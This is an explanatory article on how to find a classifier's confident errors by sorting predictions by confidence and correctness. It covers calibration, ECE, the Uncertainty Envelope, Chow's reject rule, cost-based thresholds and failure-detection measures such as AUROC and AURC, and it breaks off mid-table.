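# Finding a model's blind spots by sorting its predictions by confidence and correctness

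## Confidence scores and the errors they do not reveal

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email, or "cat" or "dog" for a photograph. Most classifiers also give each prediction a confidence score, a number usually between 0 and 1 that measures how certain the prediction is. Many organisations accept predictions with high scores automatically and send those with low scores to a person to check. This catches many mistakes, but not those with high scores. Researchers call these confident errors, high-confidence errors or, very often, "unknown unknowns". One way to find them is to sort a model's past predictions by confidence and correctness, then look for what the confident but wrong ones have in common.

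### From class probabilities to a confidence score

A neural network classifier ends by computing one raw number for each class, which engineers call a logit. A function named softmax then turns the $K$ logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$\text{softmax}(z)_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The model predicts the class with the largest softmax output, and that output is the usual confidence score. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) uses this definition. Say a network that sorts photographs into cats, dogs and foxes computes logits of 4, 1 and 0 for a picture. Softmax converts them to 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, so the network predicts "cat" with a confidence of 0.936.

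The arithmetic makes the three numbers add up to 1 whatever the picture shows, even if it is a toaster. Checking whether "cat" is right requires the true label, which has to come from outside the model. Sometimes the label arrives without any extra work. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, in *Beat the Machine* (2011), give the example of credit-card fraud, where the customer eventually reports the false charge. They contrast this with a system that screens web pages for hate speech so that advertisers can avoid them. If that system passes a hateful page as harmless, the firm that runs it will usually never find out.

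Statistical methods cannot, in general, replace labels. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved that nobody can work out a classifier's accuracy on new, unlabelled data without assuming something about how the new data differ from the old. In their example, each of two classes produces inputs along its own bell curve, and the mix of the two curves changes in the new data. One class may have become more common, or some inputs may have become more common while the chance of each label for a given input stayed the same. The unlabelled inputs look identical in both cases, but the classifier's error rate differs. Garg and colleagues also built a method that estimates accuracy from confidence scores alone. It did two to four times better than earlier methods on their benchmarks, but their proof implies that it must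 fail on some kinds of change.

### Calibration

A score of 0.9 invites the reading "right nine times in ten". A model is calibrated when that reading is correct at every level: among all predictions made with confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ turn out right. Writing $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted class, $Y$ for the true label and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence score, the condition is

$$\Pr(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1].$$

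This version of calibration concerns only the predicted class. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) also describes a stricter version, which requires the probabilities of all the classes to match how often those classes occur.

With a finite pile of predictions nobody can check the condition at each exact value of $p$, since hardly any two predictions share a score to the last decimal. The standard measure, expected calibration error (ECE), gets round this by grouping predictions into $M$ bins according to their scores. In each bin it takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, and it averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

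$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \big| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \big|$$

Here $n$ is the number of predictions, $|B_m|$ is the number in bin $m$, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of those that are correct, and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is their average confidence score. Fifteen bins is a common choice, but two are enough to show how the formula works.

Take an invented classifier that has made 10,000 predictions, all of which somebody has since labelled. It made 8,000 of them with a score of 0.9 or more, and 7,840 of those are right, an accuracy of 0.98. It made the other 2,000 with lower scores, and 1,400 of those are right, an accuracy of 0.70. Suppose the average score was 0.99 in the upper bin and 0.75 in the lower one. Then

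$$\text{ECE} = 0.8 \times |0.98 - 0.99| + 0.2 \times |0.70 - 0.75| = 0.008 + 0.010 = 0.018.$$

That ECE is low, but calibration constrains the scores only on average, so a model can have a low ECE even if its scores do not distinguish one input from another. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibration methods, describes how to lower ECE without improving anything, by replacing every confidence score with the model's overall accuracy. The invented classifier is right 9,240 times in 10,000, so it would report 0.924 for every input, and its ECE would fall to zero. With a cut-off at 0.9, all 10,000 predictions would count as confident, including all 760 errors. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) makes the same point more theoretically: a predictor that always gives the average is perfectly calibrated, just as the best possible predictor is.

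### Confident errors with and without overconfidence

A calibrated model can still make confident errors, but we can estimate how many from its average score. If the average score among the 8,000 confident predictions were 0.98 instead of 0.99, it would match their accuracy exactly, and we would expect 8,000 × 0.02 = 160 errors, which is the actual number. The scores would then be accurate as a group, even though 160 of the predictions would still be wrong despite their high scores.

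Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, turned this into an objection to earlier searches for unknown unknowns, which counted any mistake above a chosen score as a discovery. They argue that if mistakes turn up at the rate the scores imply, the search has shown only that the model performs as expected, and a sensible user will have planned for that many failures. The problem that deserves attention is overconfidence, which they define as a classifier's confidence minus its actual rate of correct classification. With an average score of 0.99, the invented classifier's confident predictions are overconfident by only 0.01, but the model made 160 errors, twice the 80 that the scores implied. When scores are this high, even slight overconfidence means many more errors than expected. No one can identify which 80 errors are the surplus,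 because overconfidence is a property of a set of predictions and not of any single one.

For the same reason, some researchers correct the confidence scores before looking for errors. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) first recalibrated every classifier, adjusting its scores against labelled data, so that the errors would not simply reflect badly scaled scores.

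Maurer and Bennette's objection is right about averages, but predictions that are well calibrated on average can still include a group with many confident errors. Suppose the 8,000 confident predictions all have a score of 0.98, and 200 of them concern photographs taken at night. The model gets 80 of the night photographs wrong and 80 of the other 7,800. Overall accuracy is still 0.98, so the confident predictions as a whole look perfectly calibrated. For the night photographs, accuracy is only 0.60, which makes the overconfidence 0.98 − 0.60 = 0.38. Half of all the confident errors come from one fortieth of the confident predictions. A slice is a set of inputs that share a describable property, such as "taken at night", and a blind spot is a slice in which confident errors are much more frequent than the scores imply.

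Real models show the same masking. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) reports how overconfident one model, a set of decision trees built with the software XGBoost, was for different groups of survey respondents. For Asian and other respondents with some college education, mean confidence was 0.561 and accuracy was 0.544. For Black respondents with some college education, mean confidence was nearly the same, at 0.560, but accuracy was 0.482. Across all groups, overconfidence ranged from 0.017 to 0.116. These scores are too low to count as confident, so the figures are not direct evidence about unknown unknowns, but they show that accuracy can differ between groups with nearly equal mean confidence. In *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration*, Gharoun, Khorshidi and colleagues (2025) make a related criticism of ECE, which is that right and wrong predictions in the same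 bin can have the same high scores, and averaging hides this.

Some generations of classifier have been more overconfident overall than others. Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that the deep networks then in use had average confidence well above their accuracy, whereas small networks of the 1990s type did not. They suggested a plausible mechanism but did not claim to have proved it: once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can reduce the loss (the penalty it minimises) further only by raising the scores. By 2021 Minderer and colleagues had identified families of image models that were both accurate and well calibrated. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) then found that several newer image models were underconfident. One of them, ConvNeXt, classified 86.2% of images correctly on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs,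 with an ECE of 0.094. An older model, the Vision Transformer, classified 81.8% correctly with an ECE of 0.038. ECE does not distinguish scores that are too high from scores that are too low, and ConvNeXt's were too low. The 2017 result therefore no longer holds for neural networks in general, at least on data that resemble the training set. An underconfident model still makes confident errors, but fewer than its scores imply.

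On unfamiliar data, however, Hekler and colleagues found that confidence rises relative to accuracy in old and new models alike. For the newer models, this mostly cancelled their initial underconfidence, which was more luck than a solution to the problem. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested models that did not start out underconfident. They put simple classifiers on top of 16 pretrained image encoders, many of them built for satellite images, and added synthetic cloud to the test images. On clear images, average accuracy was 0.84 and calibration was good. Under moderate cloud, accuracy fell to 0.34, and ECE rose above 0.2 for 15 of the 16 encoders, nearly always because of overconfidence. They conclude that withholding low-confidence predictions cannot filter out the confidently wrong ones.

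### Known unknowns and the white dog

Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost took their terms from Donald Rumsfeld, the former US defense secretary, who distinguished things we know we do not know from things we do not know we do not know. For a classifier, a known unknown is a wrong prediction with a low confidence score, and an unknown unknown, or confident error, is a wrong prediction with a high one. If the dividing line is 0.9, the invented classifier has 600 known unknowns and 160 confident errors. Where to draw the line is a choice, and moving it changes some errors from one kind to the other.

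The distinction matters because people use confidence scores to decide which predictions to check. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* describes a routine in which a person checks the photograph when the model is unsure whether it shows a cat, but nobody checks it when the model is sure. A reviewer who checked every prediction below 0.9 would find all 600 known unknowns and none of the 160 confident errors. Common methods for choosing which examples to label have the same limitation. Attenberg and colleagues remark that these methods "look exactly where we don't want to look", since they pick the cases where the model is least certain.

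*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gives the best-known illustration. A model learns to tell cats from dogs using a training set in which all the dogs are black and all the cats are white or brown. Useful details such as nose shape and whiskers are available to it, but colour alone separates the two classes perfectly in this set, so a model that uses only colour makes no mistakes there. Such a model will label white dogs as cats with high confidence.

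Ordinary testing would not expose the fault, because the scores are wrong only on animals that the developers did not think to include in their pictures. If they set aside some of those pictures as a test, the test would contain no white dogs either. Accuracy on it would be excellent, and calibration might be too.

Lakkaraju and colleagues also ran the experiment, using 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs. They split the photographs in half and removed pictures from the training half so that it held only black dogs and cats that were not black. They then searched the other half for confident errors among the animals that the model had labelled as cats. They checked true labels a few at a time, using a method that returns to groups where it has found mistakes. The search kept returning to a group of white chihuahuas and a group of brown dogs. It checked white cats much less often, since the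 model had seen them in training and mostly got them right. The errors fell into groups that a person could describe, partly because the experimenters had removed whole colours from the training set. Confident errors with other causes may not group so neatly.

### Where confident errors come from

The white dog belongs to a missing subgroup, a kind of input with few or no examples in the training data, and the model relies on a shortcut that fails for it. The same failure occurs when a subgroup is rare rather than absent. Kumar (2026) reports in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* that a model with standard training scored only 57.3% on its worst subgroup in Waterbirds, a benchmark of bird pictures with a built-in misleading cue.

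A second common cause is that the inputs change between training and use, as when clouds cover the satellite images.

Sometimes a correct prediction counts as an error because the label is wrong. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) examined the ImageNet pictures on which all of 66 classifiers disagreed with the label and found that 61% had a faulty label, compared with 11.1% of the whole set.

Finally, the inputs may not determine the outcome. Two loan applicants can fill in identical forms, and one repays while the other defaults. A model that gives both the same confident prediction must be wrong about one of them. A similar problem arises when the label is a matter of judgement. In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) studied questions about the meaning of sentences that 100 people had each answered, often differently. Dogah argues that if the readers split about evenly,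 a high score for either answer is not calibrated in any meaningful sense, even when it matches the majority. In such cases, a better model would make just as many mistakes but give those predictions lower scores.

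## Dividing predictions into three groups

Sorting predictions by confidence and correctness takes three ingredients: the confidence score of each prediction, its true label, and a confidence threshold, which is the score at or above which a prediction counts as confident. With a threshold of 0.9, the invented classifier's 10,000 predictions divide like this:

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
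| Confident (0.9 or more) | 7,840 | 160 | 8,000 |
| Uncertain (below 0.9) | 1,400 | 600 | 2,000 |
| Total | 9,240 | 760 | 10,000 |

The upper row contains two of the groups: the 7,840 confident correct predictions and the 160 confident errors. The third group is the whole lower row. It keeps right and wrong predictions together because a person will normally check all 2,000 anyway.

Two ratios summarise the split. Coverage is the share of all predictions that are confident, and the confident error rate is the share of confident predictions that are wrong:

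$$\text{coverage} = \frac{8{,}000}{10{,}000} = 80\%, \qquad \text{confident error rate} = \frac{160}{8{,}000} = 2\%$$

The model gets 9,240 of 10,000 predictions right, an accuracy of 92.4%. If a reviewer corrects every mistake in the uncertain group, the overall error rate falls from 7.6% to 1.6%.

The same 160 errors are 2% of the confident predictions, 1.6% of all predictions and 21% of all errors. Researchers report all three kinds of percentage, so it helps to check which total a paper divides by.

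### The Uncertainty Envelope

Fieldsend, Schetinin and four colleagues at the University of Exeter described a three-way count of this kind in 2003 and named it the Uncertainty Envelope. They had safety-critical uses in mind, such as medical diagnosis and air traffic control. Their classifiers were ensembles, which combine the predictions of many models. Each model was a decision tree, which classifies an input through a series of tests, each on one variable.

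The procedure, which Schetinin, Partridge and colleagues, in *Experimental Comparison of Classification Uncertainty for Randomised and Bayesian Decision Tree Ensembles*, set out in full, goes as follows:

1. Let every tree classify the input, and take the class with the most votes as the prediction.
2. Compute the share of trees that voted for that class. If 998 of 1,000 trees agree, the share is 0.998.
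3. Choose a threshold, say 0.99. A prediction with a lower share is uncertain.
4. Compare the remaining predictions with the true labels, and count them as confident and correct or confident but incorrect.

With $N$ trees, and $\hat{y}_i(x)$ for the class that tree $i$ assigns to input $x$, the vote share is

$$\gamma(x) = \max_{c} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i(x) = c]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. In an ensemble of 200 trees, the size they used on real data, a prediction is confident if at most two trees disagree with the rest.

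Schetinin, Fieldsend and colleagues give a different formula in a longer paper from the same group, *Comparison of the Bayesian and Randomised Decision Tree Ensembles*. They define the share as the fraction of trees whose output matches the "target", which normally means the true label, but they almost certainly meant the fraction that voted for the winning class. The paper's worked example uses this vote share, and its remark that the score cannot fall below $1/C$ when there are $C$ classes is true of the vote share but not of agreement with the true label. If the score did measure agreement with the true label, the method could never find a confident error. When 998 of 1,000 trees chose the wrong class, only 0.002 of them would match the true label, and the prediction would count as uncertain. It would also be impossible to compute the score for a new input, because its label is unknown.

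### Two ensembles with almost the same accuracy

Schetinin and colleagues tried the method on artificial data with two variables and two classes. They drew 250 training points and 1,000 test points from a mixture of five Gaussian distributions, three for one class and two for the other. The classes overlap, so even the best possible classifier gets 9.3% of points wrong.

One ensemble used randomisation. At each step in growing a tree, the program finds the 20 questions that best separate the classes and picks one at random, so the trees differ. The other ensemble was Bayesian. It samples trees at random, favouring those more likely to have produced the training data. The sampler can get stuck on one tree shape, so it was restarted 50 times, and 2,000 samples were kept from each run.

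The two ensembles were right equally often, but their errors fell into different groups:

| | Randomised trees | Bayesian trees |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 87.12% | 87.20% |
| Confident and correct | 78.9% | 63.3% |
| Uncertain | 9.8% | 34.4% |
| Confident errors | 11.3% | 2.3% |

These are percentages of all test points. The randomised ensemble was wrong on 12.88% of them and confidently wrong on 11.3%, so 88% of its mistakes were confident. The Bayesian ensemble was wrong on 12.80% and confidently wrong on 2.3%, or 18% of its mistakes. Although the two ensembles are almost equally accurate, a reviewer who checked every uncertain prediction would catch about four-fifths of the Bayesian ensemble's mistakes but only about an eighth of the randomised ensemble's.

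The split also tests whether the vote share is a reliable confidence score. Schetinin and colleagues reason that if 99.8% of trees agree, the chance of error is about 0.2%, so at a threshold of 0.99 no more than 1% of the confident predictions should be wrong. In fact, 11.3 / 90.2 = 12.5% of the confident predictions were wrong for the randomised trees and 2.3 / 65.6 = 3.5% for the Bayesian ones, so both ensembles were overconfident, the randomised one much more so. This is probably because trees grown from the same 250 points learn many of the same mistakes, which makes their agreement much weaker evidence than agreement among independent trees would be.

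Schetinin and colleagues conclude that the Bayesian method is superior. It may be, but the table does not settle this, because coverage was 90% for the randomised trees and 66% for the Bayesian ones. Any classifier makes fewer confident errors if fewer of its predictions count as confident. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) gives the same warning about its counts of confident errors by language models that grade other models' answers. GPT-4.1 mini, for example, made few errors at scores of 0.9 or above on the JudgeBench benchmark, but it rarely gave such scores there, so few of its judgments could be accepted. A fairer test of the two ensembles would adjust their thresholds until both had the same coverage, then compare their confident errors.

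The figures for the randomised trees also varied widely across the five training splits, because on some splits most of the predictions were uncertain. Schetinin and colleagues report two-standard-deviation intervals of 34.9 percentage points for the share of predictions that were confident and correct, and 43.7 for the share that were uncertain. The Bayesian intervals were about half as wide.

### High accuracy with low coverage, and the reverse

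On real data, the Bayesian trees sometimes produced so many uncertain predictions that a reviewer would have to check almost every case. The first comparison included a test on Ionosphere, a standard set of radar measurements with 33 variables, 200 training examples and 151 test examples. The ensemble classified 95.35% of the test examples correctly and made no confident errors, but 88.08% of its predictions were uncertain. It made 18 confident predictions and 133 uncertain ones, and a reviewer would have to check all 133 to find the 7 that were wrong. On Sonar, which has 60 variables and only 138 training examples, accuracy was 81% and every prediction was uncertain. Schetinin and colleagues attribute the uncertainty to the small number of examples relative to the number of variables, which allows for many different trees.

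The same kind of ensemble can instead make most of its mistakes confidently. In *Estimating Classification Uncertainty of Bayesian Decision Tree Technique on Financial Data*, Schetinin, Fieldsend and colleagues applied two versions of it to 20,000 company records, 88.8% of which belonged to one class. Both versions were right 91.5% of the time, and only 2.5% to 2.9% of their predictions were uncertain. Confident errors made up 7.2% to 7.3% of all predictions, or about 85% of the mistakes, so having people review the uncertain group would catch few of them.

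A plausible explanation is that the vote share measures how clearly the training data indicate which class each tree should choose, and with enough data that can be clear even when the outcome is hard to predict. Suppose 80% of companies with a certain profile are liquid. Given enough examples, every tree will vote "liquid" for that profile, so the vote share will be 1 even though one in five of those predictions will be wrong.

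Some of the group's other numbers cannot be right. Both comparisons report that the randomised ensemble classified 94.4% of the Ionosphere examples correctly but made 16.5% confident errors. Confident errors are a subset of all errors, so they cannot exceed 5.6%. The rows for Sonar and for an image data set have the same fault. The argument here relies on the artificial-data and Bayesian results because they do not have this fault.

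### Splitting the uncertain group as well

For an organisation that pays reviewers, it matters whether the uncertain predictions were mostly wrong or mostly right, as they were for Ionosphere. Later researchers therefore divide the uncertain group by correctness too, which gives the four inner cells of the table at the start of this section. *Improving model calibration with accuracy versus uncertainty optimization* (Krishnan and Tickoo, 2020) labels them accurate and certain (AC), accurate and uncertain (AU), inaccurate and certain (IC) and inaccurate and uncertain (IU). Gharoun and colleagues call the same groups true certainty, false uncertainty, false certainty and true uncertainty, respectively.

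Krishnan and Tickoo, who also turned the idea into a training objective, combine the counts into a measure called accuracy versus uncertainty:

$$\text{AvU} = \frac{n_{AC} + n_{IU}}{n_{AC} + n_{AU} + n_{IC} + n_{IU}}$$

Uncertainty accuracy, as Gharoun and colleagues call it, is the share of predictions that are either right and confident or wrong and uncertain. For the invented classifier it is (7,840 + 600) / 10,000 = 84.4%. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of classifiers that can decline to answer, lists the same quantity as "combined quality".

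AvU's weakness shows when the threshold is lowered to zero, so that all 10,000 predictions count as confident and nobody checks any of them. All 760 errors are then confident errors, yet AvU rises to 92.4%, which is the classifier's accuracy. It rises because accepting the remaining 1,400 correct predictions adds more to the score than accepting another 600 errors takes away.

Gharoun and colleagues avoid this by looking at right and wrong predictions separately. Of the invented classifier's right predictions, 7,840 / 9,240 = 84.8% are confident, and of its wrong ones, 600 / 760 = 78.9% are uncertain. They multiply the two shares and take the square root, which gives 0.818. The result is zero if every prediction counts as confident or every prediction counts as uncertain, because one of the shares is then zero.

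### What happens as the threshold moves

Raising the confidence threshold can only move predictions from the confident groups to the uncertain one. Hendrickx and colleagues describe coverage and accuracy as competing goals because anyone can improve the accuracy of the accepted predictions by accepting only the safest few.

Gharoun and colleagues provide real figures. They trained a network to sort CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs, into ten classes, and averaged the results over 30 runs. Instead of a confidence score they used entropy, a measure of how evenly the predicted probabilities are spread over the classes. They scaled it so that 0 means all the probability is on one class and 1 means every class is equally likely. A prediction counts as confident if its entropy is below the threshold, so a higher entropy threshold is a more permissive one. The first four columns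 of figures are percentages of all predictions, and the last two follow from them:

| Entropy threshold | Confident, right | Confident, wrong | Uncertain, right | Uncertain, wrong | Coverage | Confident error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40.1 | 0.05 | 51.2 | 8.7 | 40.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 59.0 | 0.32 | 32.3 | 8.4 | 59.3% | 0.5% |
| 0.4 | 70.0 | 1.04 | 21.3 | 7.7 | 71.0% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 77.9 | 2.34 | 13.4 | 6.4 | 80.2% | 2.9% |
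| 0.6 | 83.7 | 3.85 | 7.6 | 4.9 | 87.5% | 4.4% |

Every row uses the same network and the same predictions, about 8.7% of which are wrong. The share of those errors that count as confident rises from about 0.5% at the strictest threshold to 44% at the loosest. When a paper reports confident errors at a single threshold, the result therefore depends on the choice of threshold as well as on the model.

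The average error rate in the last column understates the error rate among the most recently added predictions. Raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.3 adds 19.2% of all predictions to the confident groups, and only 1.4% of those added are wrong. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 7.3%, of which 21% are wrong. AvU still rises with every step, from 48.8% to 88.6%, because even the last batch contains more right predictions than wrong ones. The square-root measure peaks at a threshold of 0.4.

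A stricter threshold can raise the confident error rate, although it always lowers it in this table. Suppose raising the invented classifier's threshold to 0.95 made 1,490 right predictions and 10 wrong ones uncertain. Confident errors would fall to 150, but only 6,500 confident predictions would remain, so the confident error rate would rise from 2% to 2.3%. This happens when mistakes are concentrated among the highest scores, as they could be for white dogs that a model mistakes for cats.

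*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026) proves that entropy and confidence thresholds are interchangeable when there are two classes but not when there are three or more. Compare a prediction with probabilities 0.60, 0.40 and 0 to one with 0.62, 0.19 and 0.19. The second has the higher top score, but the first has the lower entropy because it gives one class a probability of zero. A reviewer who checks the least certain predictions first would therefore start with the first prediction if they used confidence and the second if they used entropy.

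### Deriving a threshold from costs

The right threshold depends on what mistakes and checks cost. Suppose that an uncaught error costs £50 and that having a person check a prediction costs £5. Take a prediction that has a probability $p$ of being right. Accepting it costs £50 if it is wrong and nothing otherwise, so the expected cost is $(1-p) \times 50$. Referring it to the reviewer costs £5 whatever happens. Accepting is cheaper when

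$$(1-p) \times 50 < 5, \quad \text{that is, when } p > 0.9.$$

At $p = 0.95$ the expected loss from accepting is £2.50, so checking is a waste of money. At $p = 0.8$ it is £10, and checking pays. With $C_e$ for the cost of an error and $C_r$ for the cost of referral, the general threshold is

$$\tau = 1 - \frac{C_r}{C_e}$$

The threshold depends only on how much an error costs relative to a check. If an error costs four times as much as a check, the threshold is 0.75. The Envelope's threshold of 0.99 is appropriate when an error costs a hundred times as much.

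This is known as Chow's rule. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces it to a 1957 paper by C. K. Chow. According to *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021), Chow's better-known 1970 paper gives the best strategy when the true probabilities are known, and proves that the error rate and the share of rejected inputs each move in only one direction as the penalty for rejection rises.

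With a threshold of 0.9, the invented classifier has 160 uncaught errors at £50 each and 2,000 checks at £5 each. The total cost is £8,000 + £10,000 = £18,000, compared with £38,000 for accepting every prediction and £50,000 for checking every prediction.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer is always right, that all checks cost the same, and that all errors cost the same. If passing a hateful web page is worse than blocking a harmless one, predictions of "hateful" and "harmless" need separate thresholds, each with its own $C_e$.

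AvU increases with the number of correct predictions accepted and wrong predictions referred, so it is highest when every prediction with $p$ above 0.5 is accepted and the rest are referred. Under the rule, this policy is correct only if an error costs exactly twice as much as a check.

### When the scores are overconfident

Chow's rule requires the true probability $p$, but the user has only the confidence score. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, work out what happens if every score is too high by the same amount $\mu$. A user who sets the threshold at $\tau$ then accepts every prediction whose true probability is at least $\tau - \mu$, and they prove that the expected cost grows as the bias gets larger in either direction. If the scores are 0.05 too high, a prediction with a score of 0.90 is right only 85% of the time. Under the rule, the user accepts it at an expected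 loss of £7.50, when a check would have cost £5. If the scores are too low, the user pays for checks that are not worth their price.

Raising the threshold to 0.95 would correct a constant bias, but real biases are less regular. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju studied eight language models that had to decide whether to act on their own predictions or pass the cases to a person. They inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it passed cases on, and found the estimate too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's estimate was nearly right on average, at 80% against an actual accuracy of 78%, but in individual conditions it ranged from 38 percentage points too low to 27 too high, so no single adjustment to the threshold could have corrected it.

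Accepting the predictions for all 200 night photographs from the previous section costs 80 × £50 = £4,000 in errors, while checking them would have cost £1,000. The rule leads to the more expensive option even though the confident predictions as a whole are calibrated.

Scores don't have to be exact, because, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, the decision depends only on which side of the threshold the probability lies. If the threshold is 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. Similarly, at a threshold of 0.9, a score of 0.99 does no harm if the prediction is really right 95% of the time. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are known exactly, which never happens in practice. That is true, but inexact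 scores cause harm only when they fall on the wrong side of the threshold, as they do for the night photographs.

Unfamiliar inputs are especially likely to end up there. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons for declining to answer. An input may be ambiguous, because similar examples in the training data belong to different classes, or it may be novel, because the training data contain nothing like it. Most standard classifiers, including ordinary neural networks, learn only to tell the classes apart. Their scores can flag an ambiguous input, but they don't measure whether it resembles anything in the training data. Detecting novel inputs requires a separate model of the training data.

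### Choosing the threshold from labelled data

With enough labelled predictions, one can do without the assumption that scores are probabilities, try out several thresholds and keep the cheapest. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026) writes the average cost per prediction as

$$J(\tau) = C_e \times \text{confident error rate} \times \text{coverage} + C_r \times (1 - \text{coverage})$$

where both ratios depend on the threshold $\tau$. For the invented classifier this is 50 × 0.02 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2 = £1.80, which over 10,000 predictions comes to the same £18,000. Applied to the CIFAR-10 table with the same two costs, the formula picks the entropy threshold of 0.4, at £1.97 per prediction. The thresholds on either side cost about £2.20.

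In the robot experiments, the best policy under the formula depended on how heavily errors were weighted relative to referrals. When errors had a low relative weight, the best policy was to accept every prediction. When an error was weighted 20 times as heavily as a referral, the best policy was to refer a large share of predictions. The formula does not account for failures of the fallback, such as a mistake by the person who takes over from the robot.

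Some organisations cannot say what an error costs them, so they promise a level of accuracy instead. They might choose the lowest threshold at which 95% of the accepted predictions in a labelled sample are correct. But some thresholds will reach 95% in the sample by luck, and picking the lowest that does favours these. Brom measured this effect in two recent families of model that choose among options written in plain language. Thresholds picked this way missed the target in 147 of 190 evaluations. A stricter procedure called Learn then Test, which accepts a threshold only if a statistical test shows that it meets the target, met it in all 190. This procedure lowers coverage, because a threshold that only just reaches 95% in the sample will fail the test.

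Even the stricter procedure assumes that future inputs resemble the labelled sample. Its guarantee sometimes failed when Brom collected new test items from outside the original data, and it failed much more often when the language changed. With a threshold set on English text to guarantee 95% accuracy, one of the models, Jev, reached that accuracy in only 8 of 51 other language versions of the same task. Ordinary typing errors were also enough to break a guarantee set on clean text.

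## How well a score separates right from wrong, and what recalibration changes

The score ranks the predictions, and the threshold sets how many of the top-ranked ones count as confident. If a mistake scores higher than nearly all the correct predictions, any threshold that marks it as uncertain will also mark almost everything else as uncertain. Failure detection means using a score to rank wrong predictions below correct ones.

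### Measuring the ranking

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, use two standard measures of failure detection. Six invented predictions, four right and two wrong, are enough to compute both:

| Rank | Score | Outcome | Error rate from rank 1 down to here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | right | 0 |
| 2 | 0.97 | right | 0 |
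| 3 | 0.95 | wrong | 1/3 |
| 4 | 0.90 | right | 1/4 |
| 5 | 0.70 | right | 1/5 |
| 6 | 0.60 | wrong | 2/6 |

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen right prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Four right and two wrong predictions make eight pairs. The right prediction has the higher score in all but two of them, where right predictions at 0.90 and 0.70 are paired with the wrong one at 0.95. The AUROC is 6/8 = 0.75. A useless score has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1.

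The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) is the average of the last column. It shows how the error rate develops as a user accepts more and more predictions, starting with the safest:

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{6}\left(0 + 0 + \frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{5} + \frac{2}{6}\right) = 0.186$$

A lower AURC is better. It would be 0.089 if both mistakes were ranked at the bottom, and a random order would give 0.333 on average, which is the model's error rate. A model can therefore improve its AURC either by making fewer mistakes or by ranking them lower.

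AURC is more sensitive than AUROC to mistakes near the top of the ranking. If the two mistakes were at ranks 4 and 5 instead of 3 and 6, the AUROC would still be 0.75, but the AURC would fall to 0.164. Both measures depend only on the order of the scores, and neither requires choosing a threshold. A model can therefore have an excellent AUROC even if it gives all its mistakes scores above 0.9, as long as its correct predictions score higher.

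### Other scores against the largest probability

The softmax output of the predicted class is the simplest score, and researchers have proposed many replacements. The picture from the first section, with logits of 4, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and fox, shows how some of them work:

| Score | How to compute it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Largest class probability | Take the highest softmax output | 0.94 |
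| Margin | Subtract the second-highest probability from the highest | 0.89 |
| Entropy | Measure how evenly the probabilities are spread, from 0 to 1 (low means confident) | 0.25 |
| Maximum logit | Take the highest logit | 4 |
| Energy score | Take the logarithm of the sum of $e^{z_k}$ over all classes | 4.07 |

With two classes, the margin and entropy rank predictions in the same order as the largest probability. The other two scores in the table, the maximum logit and the energy score, contain information that the softmax outputs don't. Adding 10 to every logit raises both scores by 10 but leaves the softmax outputs unchanged. Researchers developed these two scores mainly to recognise unfamiliar inputs, which is a different task from recognising mistakes on familiar ones.

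Two other kinds of score need more than a single run of an ordinary model. Ensemble disagreement, like the vote share of the decision trees in the last section, measures how much the predictions of several models differ. Learned confidence comes from extra training, either of the classifier itself or of a second model that predicts when the classifier will fail.

None of these is a dependable improvement. Chapagai and colleagues report that in earlier benchmark comparisons no confidence score consistently beat simple baselines across tasks and changes in the data. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*, found much the same for models that recognise human actions from two inputs, ordinary video and optical flow (a map of how each part of the picture moves between frames). These are their AUROC figures, in percent, on four collections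 of clips:

| | HMDB51 | EPIC-Kitchens | HAC | Kinetics-600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
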